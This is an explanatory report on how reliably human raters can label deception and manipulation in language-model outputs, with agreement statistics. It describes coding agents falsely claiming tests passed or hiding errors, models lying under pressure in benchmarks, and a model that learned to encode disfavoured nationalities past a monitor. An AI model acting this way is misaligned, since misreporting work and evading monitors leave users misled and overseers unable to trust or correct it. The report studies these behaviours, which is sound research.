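# The reliability of human labels for deception and other properties raters cannot see

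## What is a preference label, and what can a rater not see?

Companies train language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, partly on human judgements. They pay people, called raters, to read a model's outputs and record a verdict, called a label, and they use the labels to change how the model behaves. For many qualities, such as whether an answer is polite or easy to follow, the rater needs only the answer itself. But whether an answer is deceptive depends on what information the model had, what it did out of the rater's view and what it was trying to achieve, and the rater usually sees little of this. Raters label such answers anyway, and the labels affect training whether or not they are correct.

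### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The best-known method of using labels to shape a model's behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the recipe that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers start with a model that only continues text and train it on well-answered questions until it responds like an assistant. To collect preferences, they have the model write two answers to the same prompt and ask a rater to pick the better one. They use many such choices to train a reward model, usually a copy of the same language model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. The assistant model, now called the policy, then writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.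 Raters need not read any of these answers, so the reward model applies whatever it learned from the labels, sound or unsound, to text that no person has checked.

The rater's choice between two answers is a preference label. Some interfaces offer a scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce even an eight-point scale to a plain choice before training. The standard formula linking choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

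P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores give σ(0), or 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), a penalty that is small when the chosen answer has the higher score and large when it has the lower one.

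The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes nothing. A high score means that raters would probably pick this answer over the alternatives, not that the answer is true or honest by any fixed standard.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, such as whether a sum is correct, and language models now supply much of the feedback that people once gave. Human labels still matter because it is far easier for a program to check whether code works than whether the report about the code was candid. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, suggest that current reward signals may favour working code over candid reports because candour is harder to measure.

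### Preferring an answer and calling it deceptive

A rater can also give a category label, which records whether a single output has a named property, such as "correct" or "deceptive". Developers can train on these labels too. Lambert describes reward models that learn from single solutions marked correct or incorrect. But most preference training uses comparisons, while most studies of agreement about deception ask for categories. In *DecepEval*, for example, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,532 paired tasks and had a language model label each run deceptive or not. To check the model's labels, they asked 20 volunteers whether runs were deceptive, not which of two answers they preferred. Five volunteers judged each of 100 sampled instances, and the model matched their pooled verdict 97% of the time.

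A preference label can differ from a label for honesty because it judges the whole answer. A rater may notice a misleading sentence and still choose the answer that contains it because the rest is more useful. Another may choose the honest answer because it is shorter. If both answers are deceptive, the rater may still prefer one, and the label won't record the deception. Preferences also depend on the instructions raters receive. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), prioritized helpfulness when collecting labels for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Its training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which is respectable for a difficult task, but that figure measures agreement about overall quality, not honesty.

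Evidence from direct deception labels applies only partly to preference labels. Raters who cannot pick out deceptive answers when asked are unlikely to mark them down reliably in a comparison that doesn't mention deception. Success at spotting deception on request is weaker evidence about preference labels, because raters may not look for deception unprompted or may not give it much weight.

In this report, deception means systematically causing false beliefs in someone to bring about some outcome. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false but intends someone to believe. Manipulation is influencing someone by covert means that bypass or exploit their judgement. A person can deceive someone with true statements, or manipulate them without any falsehood, for instance by playing on their fear of a deadline. Researchers dispute all three definitions, and the definitions chosen affect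 which labels count as correct.

### Four kinds of missing evidence

A property is non-observable when the material shown to the rater is not enough to determine whether it is present. This depends on the display as well as the property. For example, a rater cannot tell whether a program ran from the chat window alone, but can tell from a log of commands. Raters judging deception lack four kinds of evidence.

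The simplest thing a rater may not see is what happened in the environment, meaning the files, tools and web pages that a model works with. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that tries to install graphics drivers by typing commands. The installation fails in both versions of the example, but in the first the error appears on the screen, and in the second the assistant has redirected error messages to a system file that discards them. A rater who takes a clean screen as a good sign will prefer the second version. Lang and colleagues note that ChatGPT users could similarly give a thumbs up or down to an answer drawn from web pages they had never seen.

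Raters also cannot see what the model believed. Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 recorded sessions of developers working with coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands on their own, and collected 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected the agent or pushed back. In 22.58% of these episodes the agent had misreported its own work, sometimes by falsely claiming that tests had succeeded. Of the cause labels assigned to these misreports, 48.17% marked the cause as not evident from the log. A reader of such a log can know that the report was wrong without knowing whether the agent misread something, lost track or knew the report was false. Xu and colleagues get around this problem by putting the relevant facts in front of the agent. If a tool has just returned a message that a file does not exist, and the agent then claims to have downloaded it, ignorance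 is a poor explanation.

A statement that contradicts the evidence still doesn't show what the model intended. Xu and colleagues ran each task once in neutral form and once with an inducement, such as a reward or a threatened penalty. On tasks that involved reporting tool results, GPT 5.6-Sol's deception rate rose from 2.2% to 36.8% with the inducement. An increase that large does not look like mere carelessness, but it is visible only across many runs, and a rater has one. Deception can also be defined without reference to mental states. Scott Emmons, one of Lang's co-authors, told Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that their definition is deliberately agnostic about what goes on inside the agent. By that definition, an agent deceives if trial and error has led it to behaviour that gives people worse beliefs and serves its objective. Whether an answer is deceptive then depends on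 what training selected for, which a rater looking at one answer does not see either.

Last, a rater cannot see what happened afterwards or in other conversations. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that added code to set up missing database tables and assured the user that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its code only after that, and found that the code discarded every instruction it was meant to run. A rater who labelled the report on delivery would not have had the failed restart as evidence. Other conversations matter because deception, as defined above, is systematic, and a false assurance that may be an accident in one session probably is not if it recurs in a hundred.

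### The report that "all tests pass"

For example, a user asks a coding assistant to fix a function and make sure nothing else has broken. The assistant edits the function and reports that it is fixed and "all tests pass". Its log contains the edit but no command that runs a test.

Coding agents sometimes misreport or leave out what they did. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, compared agents' final messages with their command logs and counted the runs in which an agent claimed passing tests without having run any, hid a destructive command, or said almost nothing about its edits. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, did one of these in five of its eighteen runs and Anthropic's Claude Code in two, while most of the fourteen set-ups never did. Yang and colleagues looked more widely for false or unsupported claims in reports on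 real work. They checked 435 reports against the records of the work and found at least one such claim in 37.24% of them.

Suppose first that the rater has only the chat. She sees a fluent report that covers what the user asked for. She can judge whether it is clear and on topic, and perhaps whether the code looks sensible. She cannot distinguish it from a report by an assistant that did run the tests, because the two may be identical. If the assistant admits in the other answer that it has not run the tests, that answer will look less finished.

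With the log, she can see that the report implies a check that did not take place. This finding is substantial but limited, because the tests might still pass if somebody ran them. Yang and colleagues therefore separate claims that the records contradict from claims that go beyond the records. She also cannot tell what the assistant took to be true, since it may have carried over a result from an earlier session. The log may also be incomplete. Tang and colleagues found that their automated extraction sometimes blamed an agent for a failure because the relevant files or tool records were absent from the log. She can safely label the claim "unsupported", but she would be guessing if she labelled it a lie.

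The rater also has to read the log together with the report. In *Truthgate* (2026), a small model worked on coding tasks whose tests could not all pass. A label computed from the record of actions alone marked nine runs as containing false claims of completion. In all nine, the agent had edited the contradictory test and disclosed the edit.

The rater might also see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it wrote before its answer. If the model wrote there that the tests were never run and that the user will be satisfied to hear they passed, she has evidence of what it believed and what it was aiming for, and "deceptive" becomes a reasonable label. If it referred to a successful run that never occurred, she is probably looking at a mistake. Often the reasoning may not mention tests at all, and she then has only the log to go on. Written reasoning may also leave out what actually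 produced the answer. Three careful raters, each given a different display, could thus choose "good answer", "unsupported claim" and "deception" without misreading anything on the screen.

### Why consistency matters for training

The reward model averages over this kind of disagreement, and the policy is trained on the result. As *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, training on the logistic loss moves the reward model's predicted win probabilities towards the win rates in the human data. If a fraction p of raters prefers answer a to answer b, the best-fitting gap between their scores is ln(p/(1 − p)). Few prompts recur exactly in real data, so the reward model averages over inputs it treats as similar. If its only input is the chat, it must give two identical reports that "all tests pass" the same score, even when only one of the assistants ran the tests.

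In an invented example, nine in ten raters who can see the log prefer an honest "I have not run the tests" to the false report. The honest answer then leads by ln 9, or about 2.2 points. If coin tosses replace a fifth of the labels, the share falls to 82% and the lead to about 1.5 points. If they replace four fifths, the lead is still 0.3. Random error shrinks the lead, possibly so far that a limited set of labels no longer reveals it, but on average it does not reverse the order.

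More labels help reduce this kind of error. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters compared two summaries, so guessing would have given 50% agreement. Taking the majority verdict of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with others did not improve the reward model, which suggests that it could tolerate some noise.

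But some disagreement among raters reflects different preferences rather than noise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that fitting one score to groups that want different things can act as a hidden social welfare function, an unstated rule for trading one group's wishes against another's.

Shared error is different because adding raters does not correct it. If the same raters see only the chat, and seven in ten now choose the confident false report, that report leads by about 0.8 points and training pushes the policy towards it. A thousand more raters with the same view of the chat would only make the estimate of that lead more precise. Such a preference is plausible, since *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. These raters could agree with each other often, perhaps more often than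 raters who had studied the log and were arguing over what the assistant knew.

The usual check would not catch the false report either. OpenAI ran into this problem in early experiments, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people whose labels trained it. A good result shows that the model has learned to satisfy those raters. If none of them had the log, the false report will pass the evaluation for the same reason it won the comparison.

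## What would make a label of deception correct?

If an assistant reports running tests that it never ran, raters who have its log can see that the report is false. Careful raters can still disagree about whether it was deceptive, because they may mean different things by the word. Some definitions concern only what the report led the user to believe. Others require that the model believed something else, or that it wrote the report in order to mislead. Researchers have to choose a definition before they can measure raters' accuracy.

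### Camouflage, habit and bluff

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind looked for labelled examples on which to test lie detectors and concluded that the field lacks the ones it needs. They want examples of strategic deception, which they define as systematic attempts to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Their definition is stricter than the one Lang and colleagues use, which is based on effect, because it requires an attempt to deceive.

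Borrowing from research on animals, Smith and colleagues distinguish three levels of deception. In passive deception, something misleads just by being what it is, as a stick insect does by looking like a twig. Conditioned deception is a reflex or learned habit triggered by circumstances. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, and a dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet because whining has got it into the garden before. A model trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice probably belongs here too, since it need not be trying to make Alice believe anything in particular. Tactical deception means acting in order to influence what someone else thinks. A poker player bluffs to make her opponent believe she has a strong hand, and would play differently if she expected a call.

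Smith and colleagues focus on tactical deception because developers have other tools for the other kinds. Flattery, for instance, can mislead users badly, but developers can measure it and train against it without determining what the model intended. A model that deceives tactically and can detect when it is being tested might behave well during the measurement.

It is often hard to tell which level a behaviour belongs to. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that another team trained to summarise loan applications, with a second copy of the model reading each summary and making the decision. The training data rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which avoided the penalty and still influenced the decision. It might have been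 planning to conceal the information, or it might have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities without representing the monitor at all. Smith and colleagues would guess that it was a habit, because the training task was so narrow, but they say that confirming this would require further investigation. A rater reading one harsh summary would see the same words in either case.

### Why one transcript is not enough

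To tell a habit from a tactic, an experimenter has to change what the target knows and see whether the behaviour changes. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, habit is the better explanation. The experimenter could also tell the loan model that the reader already knows each applicant's nationality, and if the harsh wording stayed, concealment would be a poor explanation for it. Even a complete transcript doesn't contain the answer, because it records what a model did in one situation and the question is what it would have done in another.

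In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) uses an example with two coins to show how misleading a single output can be. A system flips one coin to determine whether it says it will or will not trade on insider information, and another to determine whether it says it will or will not admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it produces "will trade, will not admit", which looks like a plan to deceive even though nothing in the system selected the words for their effect on anyone.

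A language model gives every possible next word a score, and the software usually draws the word at random, with higher-scoring words more likely. A model can therefore favour the truthful answer and still produce the false one. Shkolnikov proposes looking at the scores themselves and comparing two situations. Suppose a model that has made an insider trade favours denying it. This suggests deception, but the model may just be bad at reporting trades. If it also favours confessing to trades it never made, which gains it nothing, error is the more likely explanation. If it favours the falsehood only when the falsehood benefits it, the advantage of misleading someone probably contributes to the choice.

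A rater sees neither the scores nor the comparison case. Xu and colleagues' paired runs, with and without an inducement, are a version of the same test, but one that needs only outputs. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists such comparisons as one of four ways to measure strategic deception. The other three are reading the chain of thought, checking stated intentions against later actions, and examining the model's internal activity.

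### Role-play and changed beliefs

Most chat assistants play an honest character by default, which makes deception awkward to study, so researchers often put the model in a story that encourages it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a test of how often models lie under pressure, includes one such story. The system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts, casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident when the President arrives and asks whether the documents are secure.

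When Smith and colleagues tried this on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model assured the President that everything was safe and described its own rigid posture, steady gaze and clipped voice, as a novelist would describe a character. MASK would label the reply dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. Smith and colleagues doubt the model was trying to fool anyone, since an actor who speaks false lines isn't lying to the audience.

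They then asked several Google models whether they would expect to meet prompts like these in real use. The larger and newer models generally answered that most of the MASK settings were unconvincing. When asked who had probably written such a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered that it was an AI safety researcher. This is only partial evidence, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, because a model may not consider whether a scene is real until someone asks. The comparison with an actor also assumes there is someone behind the role. A language model learned to continue text by many kinds of speakers, and its honest assistant character may itself be a role that training made the default.

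Shkolnikov raises a related objection to an experiment in which GPT-4 played an investment manager, traded on a tip and then hid the tip from its boss. He argues that because the prompt supplied the role and its objective, the experiment shows that the model can play a deceptive role to the end, but not whether it had its own aim to deceive. He does not think this makes the behaviour harmless. If the same system misled a real client about a real trade, the client would lose just as much money whether or not the system had such an aim.

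A prompt can also change what a model believes, in which case its false statement may be sincere. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. Gemini then said that it was Qwen, which looks like a lie because it contradicts what it says by default. With the MASK characters, telling the model to stop role-playing and describe itself almost always brought back its real identity, and the same request worked when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen". But when the prompt said "You are Qwen", Gemini gave up the identity only after long interrogation with convincing evidence, or in response to contrived prompts that resembled jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues think a change of belief explains this better than Gemini's training to follow its system prompt, because Gemini gave up the identity more easily when it was told to pretend.

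### Comparing what a model says with what it believes

A narrower label would record only whether the model said something it believed to be false. Smith and colleagues expect such statements to be much easier to elicit than strategic deception, and applying the label would not require determining why the model made them. However, the label would miss deception through true but misleading statements.

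MASK applies this idea to 1,500 examples. Most of them contain a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, a prompt that puts pressure on the model to misstate it, and neutral questions about the same fact. Ren and colleagues run the pressure prompt and keep the model's statement, S. Separately, they ask about the fact three times without pressure, adding two indirect questions if the proposition is a yes-or-no matter. Consistent answers count as the model's belief, B. If the answers conflict, the model has no belief on the point, and the benchmark does not count it as lying. A second language model reads each reply and extracts the value it commits to, if there is one, and a program compares the results:

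- If S differs from B, the model lied.
- If B differs from the truth, the model was mistaken.

A model that believes the poverty rate was 9% and says so is honest but wrong. One that believes the correct figure, 11.4%, and says 4% has lied. A rater who can look up the poverty rate but can't see the neutral answers would mark both statements false, without knowing that only the second was a lie. Ren and colleagues tested GPT-4o in early 2025 and found that it held accurate beliefs on 78.6% of the examples but lied on 44.5%. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

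Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand to check the automated steps, and the resulting verdicts matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time. This is evidence that the software carries out the procedure roughly as a person would, but it does not show that a person who saw only the model's reply could spot the lie. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its assigned character, whether its answer had been true. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases the benchmark had labelled honest or lying.

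The objections about role-play and changed belief both apply here. Ren and colleagues' definition of a lie includes an intent to make the listener believe the statement, but they build this intent into the scenarios and do not test for it. If the model takes the scenario as fiction, that intent may be missing. The procedure also assumes that a belief expressed in a neutral conversation survives in the pressured one, and Gemini's behaviour as Qwen suggests that it sometimes does not. Ren and colleagues anticipated some of these problems, so they excluded obvious fiction and avoided prompts claiming that "new evidence" supported the falsehood, because a model might reasonably change its belief in response.

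Shkolnikov adds a reason to distrust answers that a model gives after the event. A model that is asked to choose a secret number between 1 and 10 and reply only "DONE" may later say that the number was 7 without having chosen 7 at the start. An experimenter can switch off the randomness until the last question, so that every run is in the same state, and still get different numbers, which means the model chose the number only when it answered. This problem is less serious for facts that a model learned in training and repeats consistently, such as a poverty rate, than for a coding assistant's answer to a rater about what it believed about the tests an hour earlier.

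MASK can also miss deception because it checks a single proposition. In one example, a church's assistant knows that the building has rodents, and a visitor asks whether the staff are aware of any. The assistant says yes, then invents the reassuring details that the rodents stay well away from the sanctuary and that a pest control company is dealing with them. The proposition concerned only the staff's awareness, so MASK did not count the answer as a lie. A language model that read the whole transcript labelled it deceptive, and Smith and colleagues often agreed with that model when they reviewed such disagreements by hand. They accept that this matters less for comparing how often different models lie, which was MASK's original purpose, than for labelling individual answers.

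Researchers also cannot easily avoid the problem by training a model to lie. They have trained models with known hidden behaviours, called model organisms, which could supply reference items if the models held the beliefs their lies would require. *Did you lie?* (2026) surveys seven families of these models and finds limited evidence that most of them do. Some may have learned only to produce a certain response to a certain cue, like the model that gives Alice wrong answers.

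### Labels that leave intent out

Developers can also drop belief and intent from the definition. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft system for auditing models, labels "conversational misrepresentation", which is a material claim that conflicts with a declared body of evidence or goes beyond what that evidence supports. The evidence might be a document or the record of which tools the model called. The rubric also combines categories that a reader cannot tell apart. It uses one label for inventing a source and distorting a real one, because a transcript rarely shows which the model did.

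A definition of deception that leaves out intent is easier for raters to apply, but it still requires judgement. Fogliato and colleagues used language models as judges, and two of the models disagreed on 26 of 120 transcripts despite using the same rubric. Changing how much evidence the judge needed before flagging a claim also raised the share of conversations judged acceptable from about 80% to above 90%. A definition without intent therefore still needs a rule for borderline cases.

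*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) keeps intent as a criterion but makes the judge consider innocent explanations before inferring it. Its instructions list ten, including ordinary error, open fiction, harmless omission, and a deception the model considered but abandoned. This should prevent some hasty labels. But to rule out ordinary error, the judge still needs evidence of what the model believed, which the transcript may not contain.

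### What a transcript can show about manipulation

Manipulation is even harder to label, because it need not involve a false statement. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found no agreed definition and analysed the concept along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. Establishing this requires knowing the training set-up, which raters cannot learn from a conversation. A system may also have an incentive without acting on it. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if its behaviour can be understood as part of reasoning or planning about how to affect some objective. They stress that this makes no claim about a mind. A written plan in the transcript would be some evidence of intent. Without one, an experimenter might test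 whether the system changes its approach to preserve its influence when circumstances change, which again takes more than one run.

Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. A rater can see from a transcript whether the model disclosed what it was doing, but not whether the user noticed anyway. Asking the user helps only somewhat, because people misunderstand these systems and tend to agree when someone suggests that a system influenced them. Harm depends on what happened later and on what would have happened without the system. Raters must also judge which changes in a person are bad. A rater may recognise dangerous advice immediately, but a slow shift in someone's political views will not appear in one conversation, and raters would disagree about whether it was harmful.

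Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, object that guilt trips are a standard example of manipulation and are often fully visible. If the instructions require covert means, a rater couldn't label a chatbot manipulative for openly making a user feel guilty about leaving, unless the rater decided that the user doesn't understand how the guilt works on them.

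Lawyers can sometimes avoid the question of what a model intended. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests imputing intent from the designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims, or foreseeable effects. This may help a court decide who is responsible, but it gives a rater little help in telling a manipulative answer from a harmless one by the same product.

The definition of deception also affects which labels are consistent with each other. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, so on their view a rater who marks an answer "deceptive" but "not manipulative" has contradicted herself. The two labels would be consistent under a scheme that treats deception and manipulation as separate categories.

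### The test report under each definition

If the coding assistant's log is complete, the definitions give these verdicts on its report:

| Definition | Evidence it requires | Verdict on "all tests pass" |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (Fogliato and colleagues) | The report and the log | Yes, the claim goes beyond the record |
| Lie (Ren and colleagues) | The report and separate evidence of the model's belief | Open, since the model may believe that the tests would pass |
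| Deception by effect | Many runs, and what training rewarded | Open, but likely if the claim recurs and training favoured it |
| Tactical deception (Smith and colleagues) | Runs that vary what the user knows or can check | Open, since it could be a habit of ending reports this way |
| Manipulation (Carroll and colleagues) | Training incentives, signs of planning, the user's awareness, later harm | Open, though the report does conceal the missing check |

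Whether the assistant lied depends on which claim the rater checks. If the claim is "the tests pass", the assistant may sincerely expect them to, in which case the report is careless rather than a lie. If the claim is "I ran the tests", the assistant's command log contradicts it. MASK asks no separate belief question when the relevant facts are already in the prompt. By the same reasoning, a rater could treat the log as the assistant's belief, provided the assistant still had access to it when writing the report. But the assistant only implied that it had run the tests, and MASK looks for explicit falsehoods.

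An experimenter could investigate tactical deception by repeating the task many times and telling the assistant in half the runs that the user will rerun the tests immediately. If the assistant made the false claim much less often in those runs, the claim would seem to depend on what the user could find out. If it made the claim equally often in both halves, habit would be the better explanation.

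### How much a training label has to settle

Smith and colleagues suspect that the facts about what current models believe and intend are sometimes underdetermined. On their practical view of belief, a system believes something to the extent that assuming so helps to predict what it does. This works fairly well for animals, because an observer can usually guess what a dog wants and so infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model, both the wants and the beliefs are uncertain, and many combinations fit the same behaviour. The false test report is equally consistent with an assistant that thinks the tests passed and wants to inform the user, and with one that knows it skipped them and wants approval. In an ordinary chat, the model only makes statements, so there may be no action to show which of two contradictory statements it believes. If so, when raters disagree about whether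 a statement was a lie, there may be no fact that makes either side right. Smith and colleagues don't regard the problem as hopeless, and they see more promise in agents, because an agent's commands can contradict what it says.

On a more optimistic view, this overstates the difficulty for plain factual claims. A researcher can ask a model about a fact in many ways and see whether it relies on that fact in other tasks. Ren and colleagues give the example of a model that believes Paris is the capital of France and so directs a traveller there when asked the way to the capital. Labels used for training also may not need to identify motives. An assistant should not report that tests passed if it never ran them, and labelling the report an "unsupported claim" discourages it whether the assistant was lying or repeating a habit. Smith and colleagues themselves accept that a clearly specified behaviour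 can be a useful target even if it isn't strategic deception.

The optimists have the better case when labels are used to train a model against unsupported claims that can be checked against a record. Their labels are less useful for testing a lie detector, which might respond to a model's habits and miss deception used as a tactic, or for finding out whether training has made a model more honest. An assistant that switches from writing "all tests pass" to "everything should work now" would get fewer labels for unsupported claims, but the user might be just as wrong about the code.

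## How are agreement and observation measured?

Suppose a developer defines deception and asks two raters to apply the definition to the same 100 exchanges between a user and an assistant. The developer can count how often the raters agree from their labels alone, but needs exchanges whose true label is already known to count how often they are right. Statisticians often call agreement between raters reliability and agreement with a trusted standard validity, as *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* notes. Reliability is easier to measure, but it is not a substitute for validity, because two raters can agree almost perfectly about a property that neither of them can see.

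### Correcting agreement for chance

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It can be high because one label is common. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) describes a task in which 95% of the items belong to one category. Two raters who assigned labels at random in that proportion would agree on 90.5% of the items.

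Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raters' actual agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each rater assigned labels at random at her usual rate. The numerator is the raters' improvement on chance, and the denominator is the largest improvement possible. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

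In this invented example, two pairs of raters each label 100 exchanges and flag the ones they consider deceptive. Each rater in the first pair flags 5, and each rater in the second flags 30.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters flag | 2 | 27 |
| Only rater A flags | 3 | 3 |
| Only rater B flags | 3 | 3 |
| Neither flags | 92 | 67 |
| Percent agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 58% |
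| κ | 0.37 | 0.86 |

Both pairs disagree about six exchanges. For the first pair, the probability that both raters flag an exchange by chance is 0.05 × 0.05, and the probability that neither does is 0.95 × 0.95. These add up to a chance agreement of 0.905, so κ is 0.035/0.095, or about 0.37. For the second pair, chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, and κ is 0.36/0.42, or about 0.86.

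Artstein and Poesio explain that when flags are rare and both raters use them equally often, κ is close to the share of one rater's flags that the other repeats. That share is 2 out of 5 in the first pair and 27 out of 30 in the second, which helps explain the difference.

Real raters, like the first pair, can agree on most items and still have a low κ. For *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of news passages that may trigger cognitive biases, two trained annotators looked for cues to the bandwagon effect, the tendency to follow a crowd. One marked three of 50 articles and the other marked four. They agreed on 45 articles (90%), but chance alone would have given 87% agreement, so κ was only 0.23. The counts imply that both annotators marked only one of the same articles. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, two examiners agreed about 53 of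 60 eyes, but 52 of those shared ratings were "yes", and κ was 0.18. If the shared ratings had been split almost evenly between "yes" and "no", with the same number of disagreements, κ would have been 0.77.

Some researchers call it a paradox that κ can be low even when raters have labelled nearly every item correctly. Artstein and Poesio think the low value is justified. If almost every exchange is honest, a rater can be right most of the time by writing "honest" without reading the exchanges, so the test of reliability is agreement on the rare category. If a developer publishes the four counts, as in the table, readers can calculate either figure.

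For preference labels between two responses, if raters pick each on-screen position half the time, chance agreement is 50% and κ = 2p − 1, where p is the proportion of comparisons on which raters agree. On that assumption, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's training raters corresponds to a κ of about 0.45.

### Larger groups and missing labels

Cohen's kappa applies to two particular raters who both label every item, using categories that have no order. Developers usually employ a larger pool of raters, in which different people label different items. Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to any fixed number of labels per item. Each item's score is the share of rater pairs that agree. If two of three raters flag an exchange, one of the three pairs agrees, so the item scores one third. The average score over all items is p_o. To get p_e, the researcher pools everyone's labels, finds the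 share in each category, and adds the squares of those shares.

This pooling makes Fleiss' kappa different from an average of Cohen's kappas. Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own flagging rate, so it penalizes disagreement between a strict rater and a lenient one less. In *BAIT*, one annotator found negativity bias in 24 articles and the other in 11, with a κ of 0.47. That value is possible only if the first annotator also marked all 11 articles that the second marked, which suggests that they were looking for the same thing with different thresholds. Fleiss' kappa, which pools their labels, would be about 0.43.

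*Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) objects to Cohen's version because systematic differences of this kind are evidence that the labels are unreliable. Artstein and Poesio agree when the purpose is to find out whether other raters would reproduce the labels, as it usually is when several people label a small sample and only one person labels each remaining item. But they also see a use for Cohen's version. For example, if an optimistic stock analyst and a pessimistic one both recommend buying, their agreement is better evidence than the agreement of two optimists.

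Krippendorff's alpha covers the most cases. It measures disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o/D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, label ten items 0 or 1 and match on six. Their 20 labels are 14 zeros and six ones. Two labels drawn at random from these would differ about 44% of the time (D_e), and Meg and Owen differ on 40% of the items (D_o), so α is only 0.095. For the two pairs in the table above, α is almost the same as κ.

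Alpha is more useful when some labels are missing, because it uses every item that at least two raters labelled. It can also treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones. Hayes and Krippendorff had five people rate how newspaper articles described a political challenger, on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner, and got 159 of a possible 200 ratings. Alpha was 0.76 when they took the order of the scale into account, but 0.48 when they treated every disagreement as equally serious.

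A developer has to calculate agreement on the labels in the form that training will use. If raters choose from an eight-point preference scale and the developer then reduces their answers to "A" or "B", a high alpha for the original scale doesn't show how well the raters agreed on the reduced one.

### Where the thresholds come from

The best-known thresholds for κ come from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). Landis and Koch divided the range from 0 to 1 into five equal bands, called slight, fair, moderate, substantial and almost perfect agreement. A κ of 0.5 is moderate, and anything above 0.80 is almost perfect. They introduced the labels to discuss one example, in which two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis, and they called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". Most studies of agreement in diagnostic imaging still use these bands,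 according to the review *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*.

Krippendorff's thresholds for alpha are stricter. In his 2004 textbook, quoted in Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate*, he says that researchers customarily require at least 0.800 and calls 0.667 "the lowest conceivable limit" for tentative conclusions. A value of 0.7, which counts as "substantial" under the looser custom, would therefore support only tentative conclusions under his. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces the higher threshold to a comment in his 1980 book that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when the coding had a reliability below 0.8. That is a sensible concern for researchers looking for correlations, but it has little to do with training a model. Krippendorff later described 0.800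 as "a pretty low standard", as Artstein and Poesio report.

No single κ threshold could work for every set of items, because the same raters get different values on different sets. For example, if two raters are each right 85% of the time about both deceptive and honest exchanges, and their errors are unrelated, their κ is 0.49 when half the exchanges are deceptive but 0.15 when 5% are.

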